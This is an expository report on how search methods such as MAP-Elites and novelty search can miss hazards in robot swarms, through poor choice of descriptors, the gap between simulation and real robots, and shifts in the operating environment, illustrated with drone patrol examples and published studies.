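The 2023 study of mixed swarms by Mattson and colleagues suggests that one search can leave much for other searches to find, even when the robots are very simple. Each swarm had 24 robots, each with a single one-bit sensor. Some of the robots ran one controller and the rest ran another. Nine numbers described each swarm: four wheel speeds for each controller and the ratio between the two groups. With 21 possible values for each speed and five for the ratio, there were about 189 billion possible swarms, and each automated search tried 5,000 of them.

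Mattson and colleagues used novelty search and random sampling, each with several kinds of measurement. Software sorted each search's results into 20 clusters, and the researchers looked at the most central behavior in each one. The best version of each method found 8.7 distinct behaviors on average. Novelty search did especially badly with measurements from a neural network trained to classify general images, finding between four and six distinct behaviors. The network picked up differences that looked like noise to a person. In one set-up, 72% of the clusters from novelty search held behavior that the researchers classed as random, compared with 27% for random sampling.

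The searches did much better when a person took part. After each of 50 generations, the software showed the person the three most novel behaviors, and the person saved any that seemed interesting. This method found 16.7 behaviors on average, which Mattson and colleagues report as a 91% improvement on the best automated result. That comparison favors the new method, because the person saw 150 behaviors and the automated searches presented only 20. A person who looked at 150 randomly generated swarms saved about 12 distinct behaviors, so a fairer estimate of novelty search's benefit is 39%.

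Together, the methods found 23 behaviors, but the best single method found fewer than three quarters of them in an average trial. There may be other behaviors that no method found. One behavior, in which some robots gather in the middle while others circle at a distance along the walls, turned up in only one of the twelve automated set-ups, and that one used random sampling. An evenly spaced ring of all the robots, a well-known pattern in uniform swarms, didn't turn up in any of the four set-ups that used the hand-chosen descriptors from Brown and colleagues' earlier search.

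These results are rough because each method had only three trials and Mattson and colleagues judged for themselves which behaviors were interesting and distinct. A behavior missing from the 20 clusters may still have been among the 5,000 results, but a reviewer who gets only the clusters would miss it whether the search failed to find it or the sorting left it out.

The study counts kinds of behavior, not failures. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, asked how much of a known region of failures a search finds. One of their two systems was a car that parks itself while a pedestrian crosses its path. Only three things varied: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. This let them run tests spread evenly over all the possibilities and record which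 ones failed. They then measured the average distance from each of these reference failures to the nearest failure that a search had found:

CID = (1/m) · [d(r₁) + d(r₂) + … + d(rₘ)]

Here r₁ to rₘ are the reference failures and d(r) is the distance from r to the closest failure the search found. A search that finds 100 failures in one corner gets a poor (high) value, because most reference failures are far from that corner.

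None of the tested searches that optimize several scores at once, such as closeness to the pedestrian and the speed of the car, covered the failures better than random testing. This held for both the car and a program that recognizes handwritten digits. Changing one of the searches to reward variety closed about half of its gap to random testing, on average, but did not put it ahead.

Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to how their searches discard tests. A search drops a test if another one is at least as bad on every score and worse on one. Suppose the car passes the pedestrian at 0.5 m while doing 2 m/s in one test, and at 0.4 m while doing 2.5 m/s in another. The search can drop the first, milder failure, although it may have an entirely different cause. With two scores, the failures fill an area, but the search keeps only a line of extreme cases across it.

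They did not test MAP-Elites, and their explanation doesn't directly apply to it, because tests in different cells of a map don't compete. Within a cell, though, MAP-Elites also keeps only the most extreme test. Their result also seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' search, which found 17 types of failure in a flock of robots, compared with nine from random layouts. The number of variables may explain much of the difference. Random tests can cover a three-dimensional space fairly well, but each obstacle in the flock's arena had five variables.

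Sorokin and colleagues could measure what their searches missed because they had worked out the answer by brute force, which they doubt is feasible for larger systems. An engineer could still test her search on a smaller version of the problem, such as one that varies three variables and fixes the rest. She could also plant hazards in the simulator, such as a narrow band of wind in which two drones lose height, and count how many the search finds. If it finds all 20 planted hazards, she can say with 95% confidence that it finds at least 86% of hazards of that kind. This figure doesn't apply to hazards that differ from the planted ones, and she can plant only those she has thought of.

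## Can the chosen measurements miss the danger?

A search can simulate a dangerous run and still leave it off the map. The descriptors may give that run the same coordinates as a harmless one, and the algorithm may then discard it because the harmless run performed the task better.

### Two patrols in one cell

In one run of the patrol swarm, all 20 drones circle at 20 m from the center. In another, 18 drones circle at 10 m and the other two at 110 m, which is 10 m outside their assigned area. The mean distance is the same in both runs, since (18 × 10 + 2 × 110) / 20 = 20 m. If the mean speeds are also equal, both runs belong in the same cell, and the cell's position on the map doesn't show that two drones have left the area.

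Averaging over time hides even more. If one drone spends 30 seconds of a ten-minute run at 110 m while the others stay at 20 m, the mean distance for the whole run rises by about 0.2 m. The bands on that axis are 5 m wide, so the run would usually stay in the same band.

Switching from an average to the median helped the Norwegian drone team, but here it would make things worse, because the median is 10 m whether the two stray drones are at 10 m or 110 m. The distance of the farthest drone would distinguish the two runs, since it is 20 m in the first and 110 m in the second. But it is also 20 m when all the drones bunch together at one point on the 20 m circle, where they might collide.

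The engineer can keep adding descriptors, but they can't capture everything the swarm does. *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics* (Gomes and Christensen, 2013) explains that a swarm can behave in infinitely many ways, so any workable description has to treat many different behaviors as the same. It adds that too much merging can keep a search from finding some solutions, and that whoever decides what to merge introduces human bias.

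### What the map throws away

The two stray drones film ground outside the circle, which doesn't count toward the patrol map's score, so their run might score 0.27 and the harmless run 0.30. MAP-Elites keeps the harmless run, regardless of which came first. The finished map therefore contains no record of two drones leaving their area, even though it happened in simulation.

This loss is probably not random. Drones that collide or wander off usually watch less ground, so a score for good patrolling tends to remove the runs a safety reviewer wants to see. It also affects the rest of the search, because once MAP-Elites discards the run with the strays, it won't develop that controller into one that sends ten drones out of the circle.

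The mapping studies discussed so far don't compare remedies, but the algorithm's design suggests what each would achieve.

The simplest remedy is to log every run. If the simulator records each drone's three coordinates ten times a second, at four bytes per number, a ten-minute run takes about 1.4 megabytes and all 10,000 runs take about 14 gigabytes. Ten million runs would need 14 terabytes, so the engineer might instead store only the controllers and random seeds and replay the runs she wants to inspect. A log preserves the evidence, but somebody still has to find the danger in it, and logging doesn't change the search itself.

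She could instead score runs by the severity of the harm, for example by how far the farthest drone strays beyond 100 m. Each cell would then keep its worst run, and the search would build on it. But this requires a formula for harm, and each cell still holds only one run. If two drones pass within half a meter of each other in one run and a drone strays 10 m past the limit in another, she has to decide which is worse, and the map loses the other. A separate map for each hazard would avoid this, but each map needs its own search.

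She could also write hazard detectors, small programs that check every run for a defined danger, whatever the run's cell or score. A detector for any drone more than 100 m from the center would catch the strays immediately. Twenty drones form only 190 pairs, so checking for near misses at every step adds little computing time. But detectors don't steer the search toward danger, and they find only the dangers someone has defined. They would miss the ring of cloakroom robots around a guest until someone thought to define encirclement as a danger.

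Detectors and a log add little overhead, so every search can use both. If an accident reveals a new kind of hazard, the engineer can write a detector for it and run it on logs from years ago. Scoring by severity adds more overhead and makes most sense for the few hazards that could kill someone.

### Same robots, different discoveries

The choice of descriptors also affects which runs a search produces. In one experiment by Gomes and colleagues, seven simulated robots had to gather in a 3 m by 3 m walled arena. The team ran novelty search with different measurements, each taken every five seconds, including the robots' mean distance from the center of the group and the number of separate clusters.

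The two measurements led the search to different behaviors, although the best solutions scored about equally well with either one. A developer who looked only at scores would have missed the difference. With the distance measurement, the search often produced robots that used the walls to find one another, a strategy that Gomes and colleagues could not find in any earlier work on evolved gathering behavior. With the cluster count, it produced robots that followed one another until they formed a single moving line.

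The measurements suggest why. When robots head for the walls, their mean distance from the group's center rises above its starting value, so the search counts the behavior as new. The number of clusters may not change, because seven robots scattered along the walls form seven clusters, just as they did in the middle of the floor. Gomes and colleagues warn that a distinct behavior can vanish from the population in this way, because the search doesn't reward it as new. They identified the behaviors by watching the best solutions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each search missed. But if the hazard had been robots blocking a door in the wall, the distance measurement would have been the better choice, and the scores would not have shown that.

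Gomes and Christensen tried to spare the designer from choosing measurements by describing a swarm through its robots' sensor readings and motor commands. One version measures how much time the robots spend in each combination of readings. The other averages the readings over all robots. Both led to solutions nearly as good as those from hand-chosen measurements, and the averaging version did somewhat better than the first.

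Both versions have serious gaps for safety work. To keep the description manageable, the counting version deletes every combination that makes up less than 1% of the robots' total time. Twenty drones on a ten-minute patrol fly for 12,000 drone-seconds, so one drone could spend almost two minutes outside the circle without appearing in the description. Gomes and Christensen warn that the averaging version can become meaningless when robots do different jobs at the same time, and a patrol in which two of the 20 drones wander off is a similar case. Neither version can register anything the robots don't sense. For example, the cloakroom robots' readings would not have shown that the robots were blocking the fire exit.

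### Can a network learn what to measure?

One could reply that a neural network, not people, should choose the descriptors by learning them from examples. Mattson and Brown tested this most directly by comparing descriptors learned from partly hand-sorted images with the five that Brown and colleagues had chosen.

For the accuracy test, they took three behaviors at a time, two of the same type and one of another. A set of descriptors passed if it placed the two behaviors of the same type closer together. Guessing would succeed half the time. They then ran novelty search with each set and counted the distinct behaviors it found.

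| | One-sensor robots | Two-sensor robots |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, untrained network | 69.1% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy, hand-chosen descriptors | 84.7% | 67.5% |
| Accuracy, learned descriptors | 88.1% | 74.3% |
| Behaviors found, hand-chosen descriptors | 5.8 | 5.1 |
| Behaviors found, learned descriptors | 6.0 | 6.1 |

The hand-chosen descriptors suited the one-sensor robots, for which Brown and colleagues had designed them. On the two-sensor robots, they were only about six points better than an untrained network. The learned descriptors did better on both kinds of robot, but still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong on the two-sensor robots.

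The learned descriptors also missed a behavior that the hand-chosen ones had found. With two sensors, the robots can form one ring inside another, or follow a closed path that bends inward. Some searches using the learned descriptors found the double ring, but none found the bent path. Some searches using the hand-chosen descriptors found the bent path, but they found the double ring only when Mattson and Brown first filtered out unpromising controllers. An engineer who switched to the more accurate learned descriptors would therefore have gained the double ring but lost the bent path.

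The network can only detect what its images show. Each image has 50 by 50 pixels and covers an arena 500 units wide, so one pixel is as wide as a robot, and a near miss can look just like a collision. The image also covers only the last 160 of 1,200 time steps, so an earlier crash won't show up unless it changes how the robots move later. Mattson and Brown point out that behavior involving wireless communication would need other data as well. These limits matter if someone wants to use the network to look for accidents, but they aren't flaws in a tool for sorting patterns of movement.

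The person who sorts the images has a similar influence. Someone who sorts by shape would put two rings in the same class even if one had a guest inside. A safety specialist who sorted runs by how dangerous they looked would produce different descriptors, perhaps more useful ones. This is worth testing, though she too could judge only what was visible in the images.

Mattson and colleagues removed the human judge in their 2025 study. They gave a network 6,000 short videos of randomly chosen controllers. Software cropped and rotated each video to make two altered copies, and the network learned to treat those copies as the same behavior and all other videos as different. This also trains it to ignore certain differences. If a crop cuts the two stray drones out of one copy, the network learns to describe the patrol the same way with or without them. Rotation similarly trains it to treat drones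 massed at the northern edge of the circle as equivalent to drones massed at the southern edge, even if the crowd is at only one edge.

The videos may also miss rare behaviors. If one random controller in 10,000 produces a certain pattern, there is a 55% chance that 6,000 videos contain no example of it. The network may still give an unfamiliar pattern an unusual description, but its training does not ensure this.

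In this study, Mattson and colleagues ran three searches with each set of descriptors, and each search returned ten results. Searches using the hand-chosen descriptors or those learned by the group's previous method never found a swarm that spreads apart. Searches using the new descriptors found two such swarms on average, but one of the three missed the rotating ring, one of the best-known patterns for these robots.

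Three searches are too few to rank the methods, but comparing the two studies is more useful. In 2023, searches with the same hand-chosen descriptors had returned about two spreading swarms each. Those robots also had a single one-bit sensor, but there were 24 of them instead of eight, and the simulator was simpler. A set of descriptors that works on one swarm may therefore miss a basic behavior in another that seems similar.

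### Does emergence depend on the observer?

Vega, Mattson and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Swarm Chemistry*, choose measurements to fit the behavior they are looking for. They note that mean distance from the center can't distinguish a swarm that has spread out evenly from one that has merely moved apart, so for even spreading they measure how much the distances between nearest neighbors vary. For a rotating ring, they use what they call circliness:

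c = (farthest distance − nearest distance) / nearest distance,

where both distances run from a robot to the center of the group. The robots form a ring if c is below 0.01 and they are moving at their set speed.

This would easily separate the two patrols. If the two strays are on opposite sides, the group's center stays put, and c is 0 for the first run and (110 − 10) / 10 = 10 for the second. But c is also 0 for the robots encircling a guest, just as it would be if the ring were empty. Vega and colleagues acknowledge that there are infinitely many possible measurements and that users choose them based on their own understanding of the behavior.

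Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, go further and argue that whether a behavior is emergent depends on the observer. Their example is six evenly spaced objects moving around a circle. They could be parts of one rigid wheel, separate objects carried by a current, or robots reacting to one another, and their paths would be identical. Two people watching the same system at the same moment can therefore disagree about whether its behavior is emergent, depending on how closely they look, how much of the surroundings they take in, and what they already know.

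Danger is less subjective than emergence. The two stray drones are 10 m outside the circle no matter who is watching, and a detector can establish that without anyone deciding whether their behavior is emergent. The observer matters more for hazards that nobody has listed. A robotics engineer might admire a neat ring where someone who manages crowds would notice that the people inside can't get out. Developers who rely on people to spot unexpected dangers in a map should therefore choose reviewers with different expertise.

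Vega and Nowzari stress that groups that look alike in controlled conditions can react very differently to a disturbance. Drones that fly a ring along fixed paths and drones that hold the same ring by reacting to their neighbors would share a cell on any map that uses only their movements. If one drone stops, those on fixed paths may fly into it, while the others may slow down and bunch up behind it. The engineer could tell the two apart by stopping one drone halfway through each run and using the smallest gap between drones afterward as a descriptor.

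### What a second set of measurements would reveal

Using several sets of descriptors might reveal behaviors that a single set misses. *Ensemble Feature Extraction for Multi-Container Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Cazenille, 2021) describes a method that builds several maps at once, each with its own learned descriptors, and reports more diverse solutions than with a single set. The double ring and the bent path also suggest that different sets miss different behaviors. But more diverse solutions may not include more dangerous ones, and neither study tested whether extra descriptors reveal more hazards.

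If the engineer has kept her logs, she can start, with almost no effort, by remeasuring all the runs in one cell with another set of descriptors. If the farthest drone is at 20 m in some runs and at 110 m in others, the original descriptors have grouped runs that she needs to keep apart. If she finds no such difference, she has learned less, because the original search was not designed to find strays and may never have produced any.

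A fuller check requires a new search for each set. At 16 hours per map, as for the Norwegian drones, five sets would take a little over three days. The human work is probably the larger burden, since someone has to design the sets and review up to five times as many results. Combining all the descriptors in one map is impractical, because ten descriptors with 20 intervals each would produce about ten trillion cells.

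The overlap between two searches can be used to estimate roughly how many kinds of hazard both have missed. If one set of descriptors leads to 20 kinds and another to 15, with ten in common, the engineer knows of 25. The second search found half of the kinds that the first one found. If it also found about half of all the kinds that exist, the total is around 30, and about five remain undiscovered.

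That estimate assumes that the two sets fail independently, which may be far from true. Mattson and Brown's learned and hand-chosen descriptors both describe how the robots move. Two such sets would both miss a guest trapped inside a ring of robots, and their results could agree closely because they miss the same things. The second set provides a real check only if it uses different information, such as radio traffic or the positions of people nearby, and the simulator has to include that information.

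## Does a map made in simulation hold for real robots?

A map can use the right measurements and still be wrong about the real swarm, because every run on it was simulated. Roboticists call the difference between how robots behave in simulation and in reality the reality gap. Because of this gap, a map can show dangers that never occur on real robots and miss others that do. Researchers have often checked whether simulated behaviors work on real robots, but they have rarely looked for real behaviors that did not appear in simulation.

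### How a small error spreads through a group

Suppose the 20 patrol drones fly in a line at 4.2 m/s, and each brakes when it detects the drone ahead braking. The simulator assumes a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, but the real drones take 0.3. The extra 0.1 seconds shrinks each gap between neighbors by 0.42 m. But the delays add up along the line, so the last drone starts to brake 1.9 seconds later than in simulation, and the whole line ends up about 8 m shorter.

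A simulator can also misrepresent how errors are related. Simulators commonly give each sensor independent random errors, but *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* points out that the errors of real sensors partly rise and fall together. Radio failures could also be related. If each of the 20 radios fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are silent at any moment is one in 10²⁰. If the failures have a common cause, such as interference over part of the circle, all 20 could be silent 10% of the time. A simulator that assumes independence could have the right failure rate for each radio and still almost never test a swarm that has lost all communication.

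Contact between robots is another weak point. *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design* (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, 2021) compared simulated and real swarms of 20 e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots. The real robots clustered more, mostly against the walls, probably because they got stuck where simulated robots slipped past walls and one another. The real robots also differed slightly in their sensors and motors, so some followed squashed, irregular paths where the simulated robots circled neatly. Crowding made both problems worse.

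If the cloakroom's fire exit were in the wall, those clusters of real robots could block it, even though the same controller looked harmless on the map.

### Why search makes the gap worse

A simulator's errors may or may not inflate the score of a single controller that an engineer writes by hand. But a search tries thousands of controllers and keeps the ones with the highest scores, which favors those whose scores are inflated. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) warns that evolution may exploit features that exist only in the simulation. The fast vertical sheets that Mouret and Clune found were probably an example.

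For example, suppose 100 controllers compete for one cell of the patrol map, and all of them would score 0.60 in reality. If the simulator's errors shift their scores up or down with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner will typically score about 0.73 in simulation. Unlike with lucky runs, repeating the runs won't fix this, because the simulator makes the same error each time. Novelty search has a similar weakness. A behavior that only faulty physics allows will probably be unlike anything on record, so the search rewards it.

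The experiment by Hasselmann and colleagues is strong evidence that the search itself causes much of the performance loss on real robots. They tested nine methods that evolve neural networks to control robots. Each method produced ten controllers for each of five tasks, such as foraging and gathering in one place. In simulation, all nine did significantly better than robots that wander at random. On the real robots, the methods did only marginally better than random wandering, and the differences between them disappeared.

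The random walk performed about equally well in simulation and reality, so the simulator was reasonably faithful for robots that had not been optimized by a search. A method called Chocolate, which assembles controllers from ready-made behaviors such as "stop" or "move toward the light", lost much less performance on real robots than the neural networks did. All the methods used the same simulator and robots, so the difference came from the controllers, which had adapted too closely to the conditions of the search (overfitting).

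The usual precautions did not prevent it. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) lists three: modeling the sensors from real readings, adding noise to the simulation, and finishing the search on real hardware. Every method in the e-puck experiment used noise and random starting positions. Searching on hardware avoids the simulator's errors, but a search for accidents would have to cause them with real robots.

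A map of simple controllers should overfit less than a map of neural networks, because a controller with four numbers has less room to adapt to a simulator's quirks. Hasselmann, Ligot and Birattari (2023) try to combine the benefits of both. Their method uses a quality diversity search to build a repertoire of neural networks, then assembles controllers from that repertoire. They tested the resulting controllers in simulation and on real robots, but they aimed to design good controllers, not to find out whether the repertoire left out anything dangerous.

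### When the better controller turns out worse

The gap between simulation and reality affects some controllers more than others, so an engineer can't rely on simulation to compare them. One controller can outperform another in simulation but perform worse on real robots, which *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments* (2018) calls a rank inversion.

Ligot and Birattari's *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* (2022) describes an earlier case from their research group in Brussels. The group compared EvoStick, which evolves neural networks, with Vanilla, a forerunner of Chocolate, on foraging and on gathering in one of two areas. EvoStick did better in simulation, but Vanilla did better on 20 real e-pucks. Differences can also appear only on real robots. In *Show me what you want* (2023), three design methods performed about equally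 well in simulation on four tasks, but two of them beat the third on one of those tasks with real robots.

A recent study with Kilobots also found a reversal, though the evidence is weaker. *Comparing simulation and physical kilobots performance in two ant-inspired foraging behaviours* (Ellis, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) timed how long a robot took to find "food" by wandering alone or by following a leader along a trail of beacons. In the largest arena, real robots had a shorter median time with a leader (120 seconds) than alone (157 seconds). In simulation, the median was shorter alone (259 seconds) than with a leader (317 seconds).

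None of these direct comparisons was statistically significant. Only five real trials had a leader, while 15 did not. Ellis and colleagues found significant differences after combining the same trials into thousands of pairs, but this added no new data. They also used slightly different movement rules in the simulator, so physics may not explain the whole reversal. At most two robots moved at a time, so the study barely tested swarm behavior. However, simulated robots sometimes got stuck in a corner and toppled over, which real ones never did, so the study does contain a clear example of a false alarm.

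Each cell of a behavior map keeps only its highest-scoring entry, so the map can discard the wrong one if simulation and reality rank the entries differently. For example, a scenario map might give higher scores to smaller gaps between drones. If two scenarios in the same cell bring drones within 0.5 m and 0.8 m of each other in simulation, the map keeps the first. If the real gaps would be 0.9 m and 0.1 m, it has kept the safer scenario and discarded the dangerous one.

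### A second simulator as a check

Testing controllers in a different simulator from the one used to generate them can reveal overfitting without real robots. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari generated controllers in one simulator and tested them in another that differed only in its noise settings. They had chosen the settings by trial and error to reproduce the reversal between EvoStick and Vanilla. In the second simulator, wheel noise was three times as strong, light-sensor noise was 18 times as strong, and the chance that a robot failed to locate a neighbor was 90% instead of 85%.

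Performance dropped even though the new simulator was no more complex than the old one. A drop can therefore occur whenever a controller moves to conditions that differ from those in which it evolved, not only when it moves from simulation to a more complex reality.

Ligot and Birattari (2022) tested whether altered simulators can predict performance on real robots. They collected 1,021 controllers whose real-robot performance had been measured in earlier studies, covering 18 design methods and 45 tasks. They predicted each controller's performance with the simulator used to design it, with the altered simulator, and with a simulator whose noise settings they drew at random from a fixed range. They also compared 43,520 pairs of controllers to see whether each simulator correctly predicted which one did better in reality. The errors below are the square roots of the median squared errors they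 report.

| Simulator used for the prediction | Typical error, relative to real performance | Picked the better of two controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Design simulator | 100% | 47% |
| Altered simulator | 51% | 54% |
| Randomly altered simulator | 64% | 51% |

The design simulator did no better than chance at picking the better of two controllers. For evolved neural networks, its predictions were typically off by about five times the real performance, but for controllers built from ready-made parts or written by people, they were off by only about 30%. The altered simulator helped most when the two controllers came from different families of methods, where it picked the better one 67% of the time.

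The altered simulator was useful because it differed from the original, not because it was more realistic. Ligot and Birattari tested its realism by using it to design new controllers, which they then ran on real robots. EvoStick's controllers lost 86% of their simulated performance, compared with 81% for those designed in the original simulator. Chocolate's lost 25% when designed in the altered simulator and 29% when designed in the original.

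Engineers already compare results across simulators. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* treats a large drop in performance between two simulators as a sign that a controller won't transfer well to real robots. For the patrol map, rerunning all 340 stored runs in 30 altered simulators would take 10,200 simulations, about as many as the original search. A collision that appears in only one simulator is more likely to be an artifact, while a harmless run that becomes a collision in several of them is worth testing in flight.

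Both uses extrapolate from Ligot and Birattari, who predicted how well swarms do their tasks, not how often they cause harm. Their altered simulators also differed only in noise. If every version lets robots slide smoothly along walls, none will show the clusters at the fire exit.

### Carrying discovered behaviors over to eight robots

The 2025 study by Mattson and colleagues is the most direct attempt to test whether a set of behaviors discovered in simulation holds on real robots. They were looking for the "complete set" of behaviors that can be deployed on hardware, not all those a simulator can produce. They used eight HeRo+ robots, costing about $80 each, in a walled 170 by 142 cm arena.

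To calibrate the simulator, they first measured what the real robots could do, then put those measurements into the simulator and compared its results with the real robots' behavior. Where the two disagreed, they changed the robot or the simulator, whichever was easier to fix.

The original infrared sensor could not detect another robot more than 25 cm away, and at that distance it missed half the time. The team added a laser sensor with a range of 2 m. Robots jammed when one hit another's wheels, so each robot got a 3D-printed bumper. The team also moved the devices that measure wheel rotation, which had often given false readings. At full speed, the robots passed one another too quickly to react, so the simulator limited them to 9 cm/s, although they could reach 20 cm/s. The team also made robots collide on purpose and adjusted the simulator's friction until its collisions looked right.

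The team ran six searches of 5,000 controllers each, three with hand-chosen descriptors and three with learned ones. The searches returned 60 representatives, 30 of which showed a recognizable group behavior. The team tried all 30 on the real robots from nearly the same starting positions as in simulation. For comparison, they ran three more searches in a simulator with almost none of the calibration.

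| | Calibrated simulator | Uncalibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers tried on real robots | 30 | 18 |
| Worked on the first attempt | 20 | 4 |
| Worked within three attempts | 27 | 5 |

The three behaviors that transferred to real robots were gathering, spreading apart and forming a rotating ring. The uncalibrated searches also found controllers that made robots mill around or slide along the walls, but none of these worked on hardware. Friction stopped the real robots at the walls, and milling robots collided head-on and couldn't slip free. Milling and wall-sliding were two of the three patterns that Brown and colleagues reported as new in 2018. Mattson and colleagues conclude that the calibrated searches correctly left them out, which is reasonable for these particular robots.

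The calibration helped, though the comparison doesn't show which change mattered most. The result also seems to conflict with Ligot and Birattari's finding that a different simulator did not produce better controllers. But they changed only the noise, whereas Mattson and colleagues corrected known errors in friction, speed and the robots' shape, and used controllers consisting of only four numbers.

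The study is much weaker evidence about the complete set. The team never deployed the other 30 representatives, which they classed as "random". That class includes robots that crash into walls or don't move at all, and a safety engineer would want to know whether any of them do something worse on hardware. The team also counted a behavior as reproduced if the group as a whole looked right, without checking each robot's path. This standard is sensible for a rotating ring, but it provides little information about near misses between two robots. The simulator limited the speed to 9 cm/s, so the results don't cover what the same robots might do at 20 cm/s.

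### Making the simulated robots worse than the real ones

In *Simulate Less, Expect More*, a technical report from George Mason University, Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2025) doubt that engineers always need to close the reality gap. They make the simulated robots less capable than the real ones, with noisier movement and poorer sensors. If the simulated robots can form a pattern despite these handicaps, the real ones should be able to form it too.

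They tried this with Flockbots, two-wheeled robots 15 cm across, and aimed to have them form a rotating ring, which they call milling. They timed five of the robots over a 2 m track and found, for example, that robots told to drive at 25 mm/s averaged about 22 mm/s. They also measured how reliably one robot detected another at different distances and angles. In the simulator, they then used a wider spread of speeds and a smaller field of view than they had measured.

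Next, they varied the speed and turning rate of nine simulated robots and charted the results in four regions: a stable ring, a ring with constant collisions, robots that spread out to the walls, and robots that jammed. The chart resembles a behavior map, but its axes are settings the engineer can choose rather than measurements of what the swarm did. In the middle of the ring region, the robots drove at 0.15 m/s and turned about 43 degrees (0.75 radians) each second. With these settings, nine real robots formed a ring the first time the team ran them together.

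The chart was right in five of nine live experiments with different settings. In the other four, the real robots formed a ring more easily than the simulation predicted. Vega and colleagues wanted a ring, so this was good news for them. If the ring were the hazard, as it was around the cloakroom guest, the chart would have missed the hazard in those four experiments.

The bias depends on the kind of hazard. Poor sensors and erratic movement probably cause more collisions, so a harsh simulator should overstate those. But they also break up orderly patterns, so the simulator will understate any danger that requires coordination. Vega and colleagues require the simulated robots' possible paths to include every path that a real robot could take. The simulator can therefore produce the ring, but it may not do so often enough for a search to find it. An engineer who worries about both kinds of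 hazard may need both a harsh simulator and an idealized one.

Vega and colleagues also used the method to reject two other types of robot. Small floating robots and robots with poor sensors produced no useful group behavior in simulation, and the team says this result saved them months of tinkering. They may be right, but because the simulator underestimated the Flockbots, its results can't establish that the other robots were incapable of useful behavior. Wrongly ruling out a dangerous behavior in a safety review would be a much worse mistake than giving up on a workable robot during design, which costs some money.

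### False alarms and missed hazards

Suppose the engineer is checking a map of patrol scenarios with 340 filled cells, 17 of which contain collisions. She recreates those 17 scenarios with real drones. She might fly the drones at different heights and count a collision whenever one passes directly over another, although this leaves out physical contact and changes how each drone's airflow affects the others. If 12 of the 17 collisions happen again, the other five are probably false alarms.

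One flight per scenario would be too few. In the study with HeRo+ robots, ten of the 30 calibrated controllers failed on the first attempt, but seven of those ten worked on the second or third. If the behaviors had been hazards, an engineer who tested each controller only once would have wrongly dismissed seven of them.

Repeating the 17 scenarios cannot show whether the 323 cells that looked harmless are safe. All 17 hazards could be real, and the simulator could still have missed dozens of others. To find out, she also has to fly a random sample of the scenarios that looked harmless, because the ones she finds suspicious may not be typical.

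Suppose she makes 30 flights, each from a randomly chosen cell that the map marks harmless, and has no incident. At 95% confidence, the chance of an incident on such a flight could still be as high as about 9.5%. If every dangerous cell caused an incident each time it was flown, about 31 of the 323 cells could be dangerous. To bring the limit down to 1%, she would need 299 flights without an incident. At ten minutes each, 30 flights take five hours and 299 take about 50.

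This limit assumes independent flights and gives every harmless cell equal weight, so it isn't an accident rate for ordinary missions. If one of the 30 flights ends in a collision, the limit rises to about 15%, but she also has a specific event that the simulator failed to predict, which is more valuable. She can then look for the physics missing from the simulator and run the search again.

None of the hardware studies discussed here randomly sampled the behaviors judged harmless. The closest thing to a count of missed hazards is the four unexpected rings among the Flockbots, which Vega and colleagues found while checking how well their chart predicted a behavior they wanted.

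### How wrong can the simulator be?

Developers could respond that this is too much to require of a map, because live tests will determine whether the swarm is safe and the map only has to show where to run them. The Flockbot experiment supports this view, since a chart that was wrong in four of nine cases still led the team directly to a setting that worked.

For false alarms, this response holds up even if the simulator is very inaccurate. Suppose 1% of scenarios cause a collision in reality, and the engineer can make 50 test flights. If she picks scenarios at random, she has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one collision. If she flies 50 scenarios flagged by the map and only one in ten of the flags is correct, her chance is over 99%. If only one in 50 is correct, it is still 64%. The map stops helping only when at least 99% of its flags are false, because a flagged scenario is then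 no more likely to cause a collision than a random one.

A much smaller error in the simulator can make the map miss a hazard. If the wall friction is wrong, the simulated robots might never cluster in front of an exit, and testers following the map would run every live test somewhere else. Fifty guided tests would then be less likely to reveal the problem than 50 random ones, and the clean record would make the swarm look safer than it is. The simulator's overall accuracy matters less than whether it can produce each kind of hazard, so any official validation of a military simulator would have to check each kind separately.

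The engineer should therefore keep some of her flights random, even though they find fewer accidents. Thirty random flights have about a 95% chance of revealing a missed hazard that affects one flight in ten, but only a 26% chance if it affects one in 100. For rarer hazards, she has to test the physics directly, as Mattson and colleagues did when they made their robots collide on purpose. Pushing robots against a wall for a few minutes could show that they stick to it, and she could correct the simulator before the search begins.

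## Does a map hold when the environment, mission or enemy changes?

Even with a perfect simulator, a map describes only the environments that the search included, because the behavior Φ(u, e) depends on the environment e as well as the controller u. A controller map made in one environment, e₀, records Φ(u, e₀) for many controllers u, but it contains no results for any of them in another environment, e₁. A scenario map covers more environments, but only for one controller.

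Distribution shift occurs when the conditions in use differ from the conditions tested. The swarm may meet something that no test run included, such as a new type of jammer. It may also meet only familiar conditions but in different proportions, such as when a rare condition becomes common.

The safety claim for a swarm is that Φ(u₀, e) is never in H, and in military use nearly every term in that claim can change. Terrain, weather and jamming change the environment e, and an enemy changes it on purpose. Losses change the number of drones, which an engineer can treat as part of e. A software update replaces the program u₀, so the old scenario map describes a program no longer in use. A new task can change H, because flying at a height of 20 m is harmless over open sea but not over a market.

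### The same drones with fifty times as many accidents

Suppose the patrol swarm has an accident in 5% of missions when an enemy jams its radios, and in 0.01% of all other missions. If q is the share of missions with jamming, the overall accident rate is

r = q × 5% + (1 − q) × 0.01%.

If jamming occurs in 1% of missions, the accident rate per mission, r, is about 0.06%. If it occurs in 60% of missions, r is about 3%, or fifty times higher. Over 1,000 missions, the expected number of accidents rises from less than one to 30, even though the drones and their program are the same and the separate accident rates with and without jamming are still correct.

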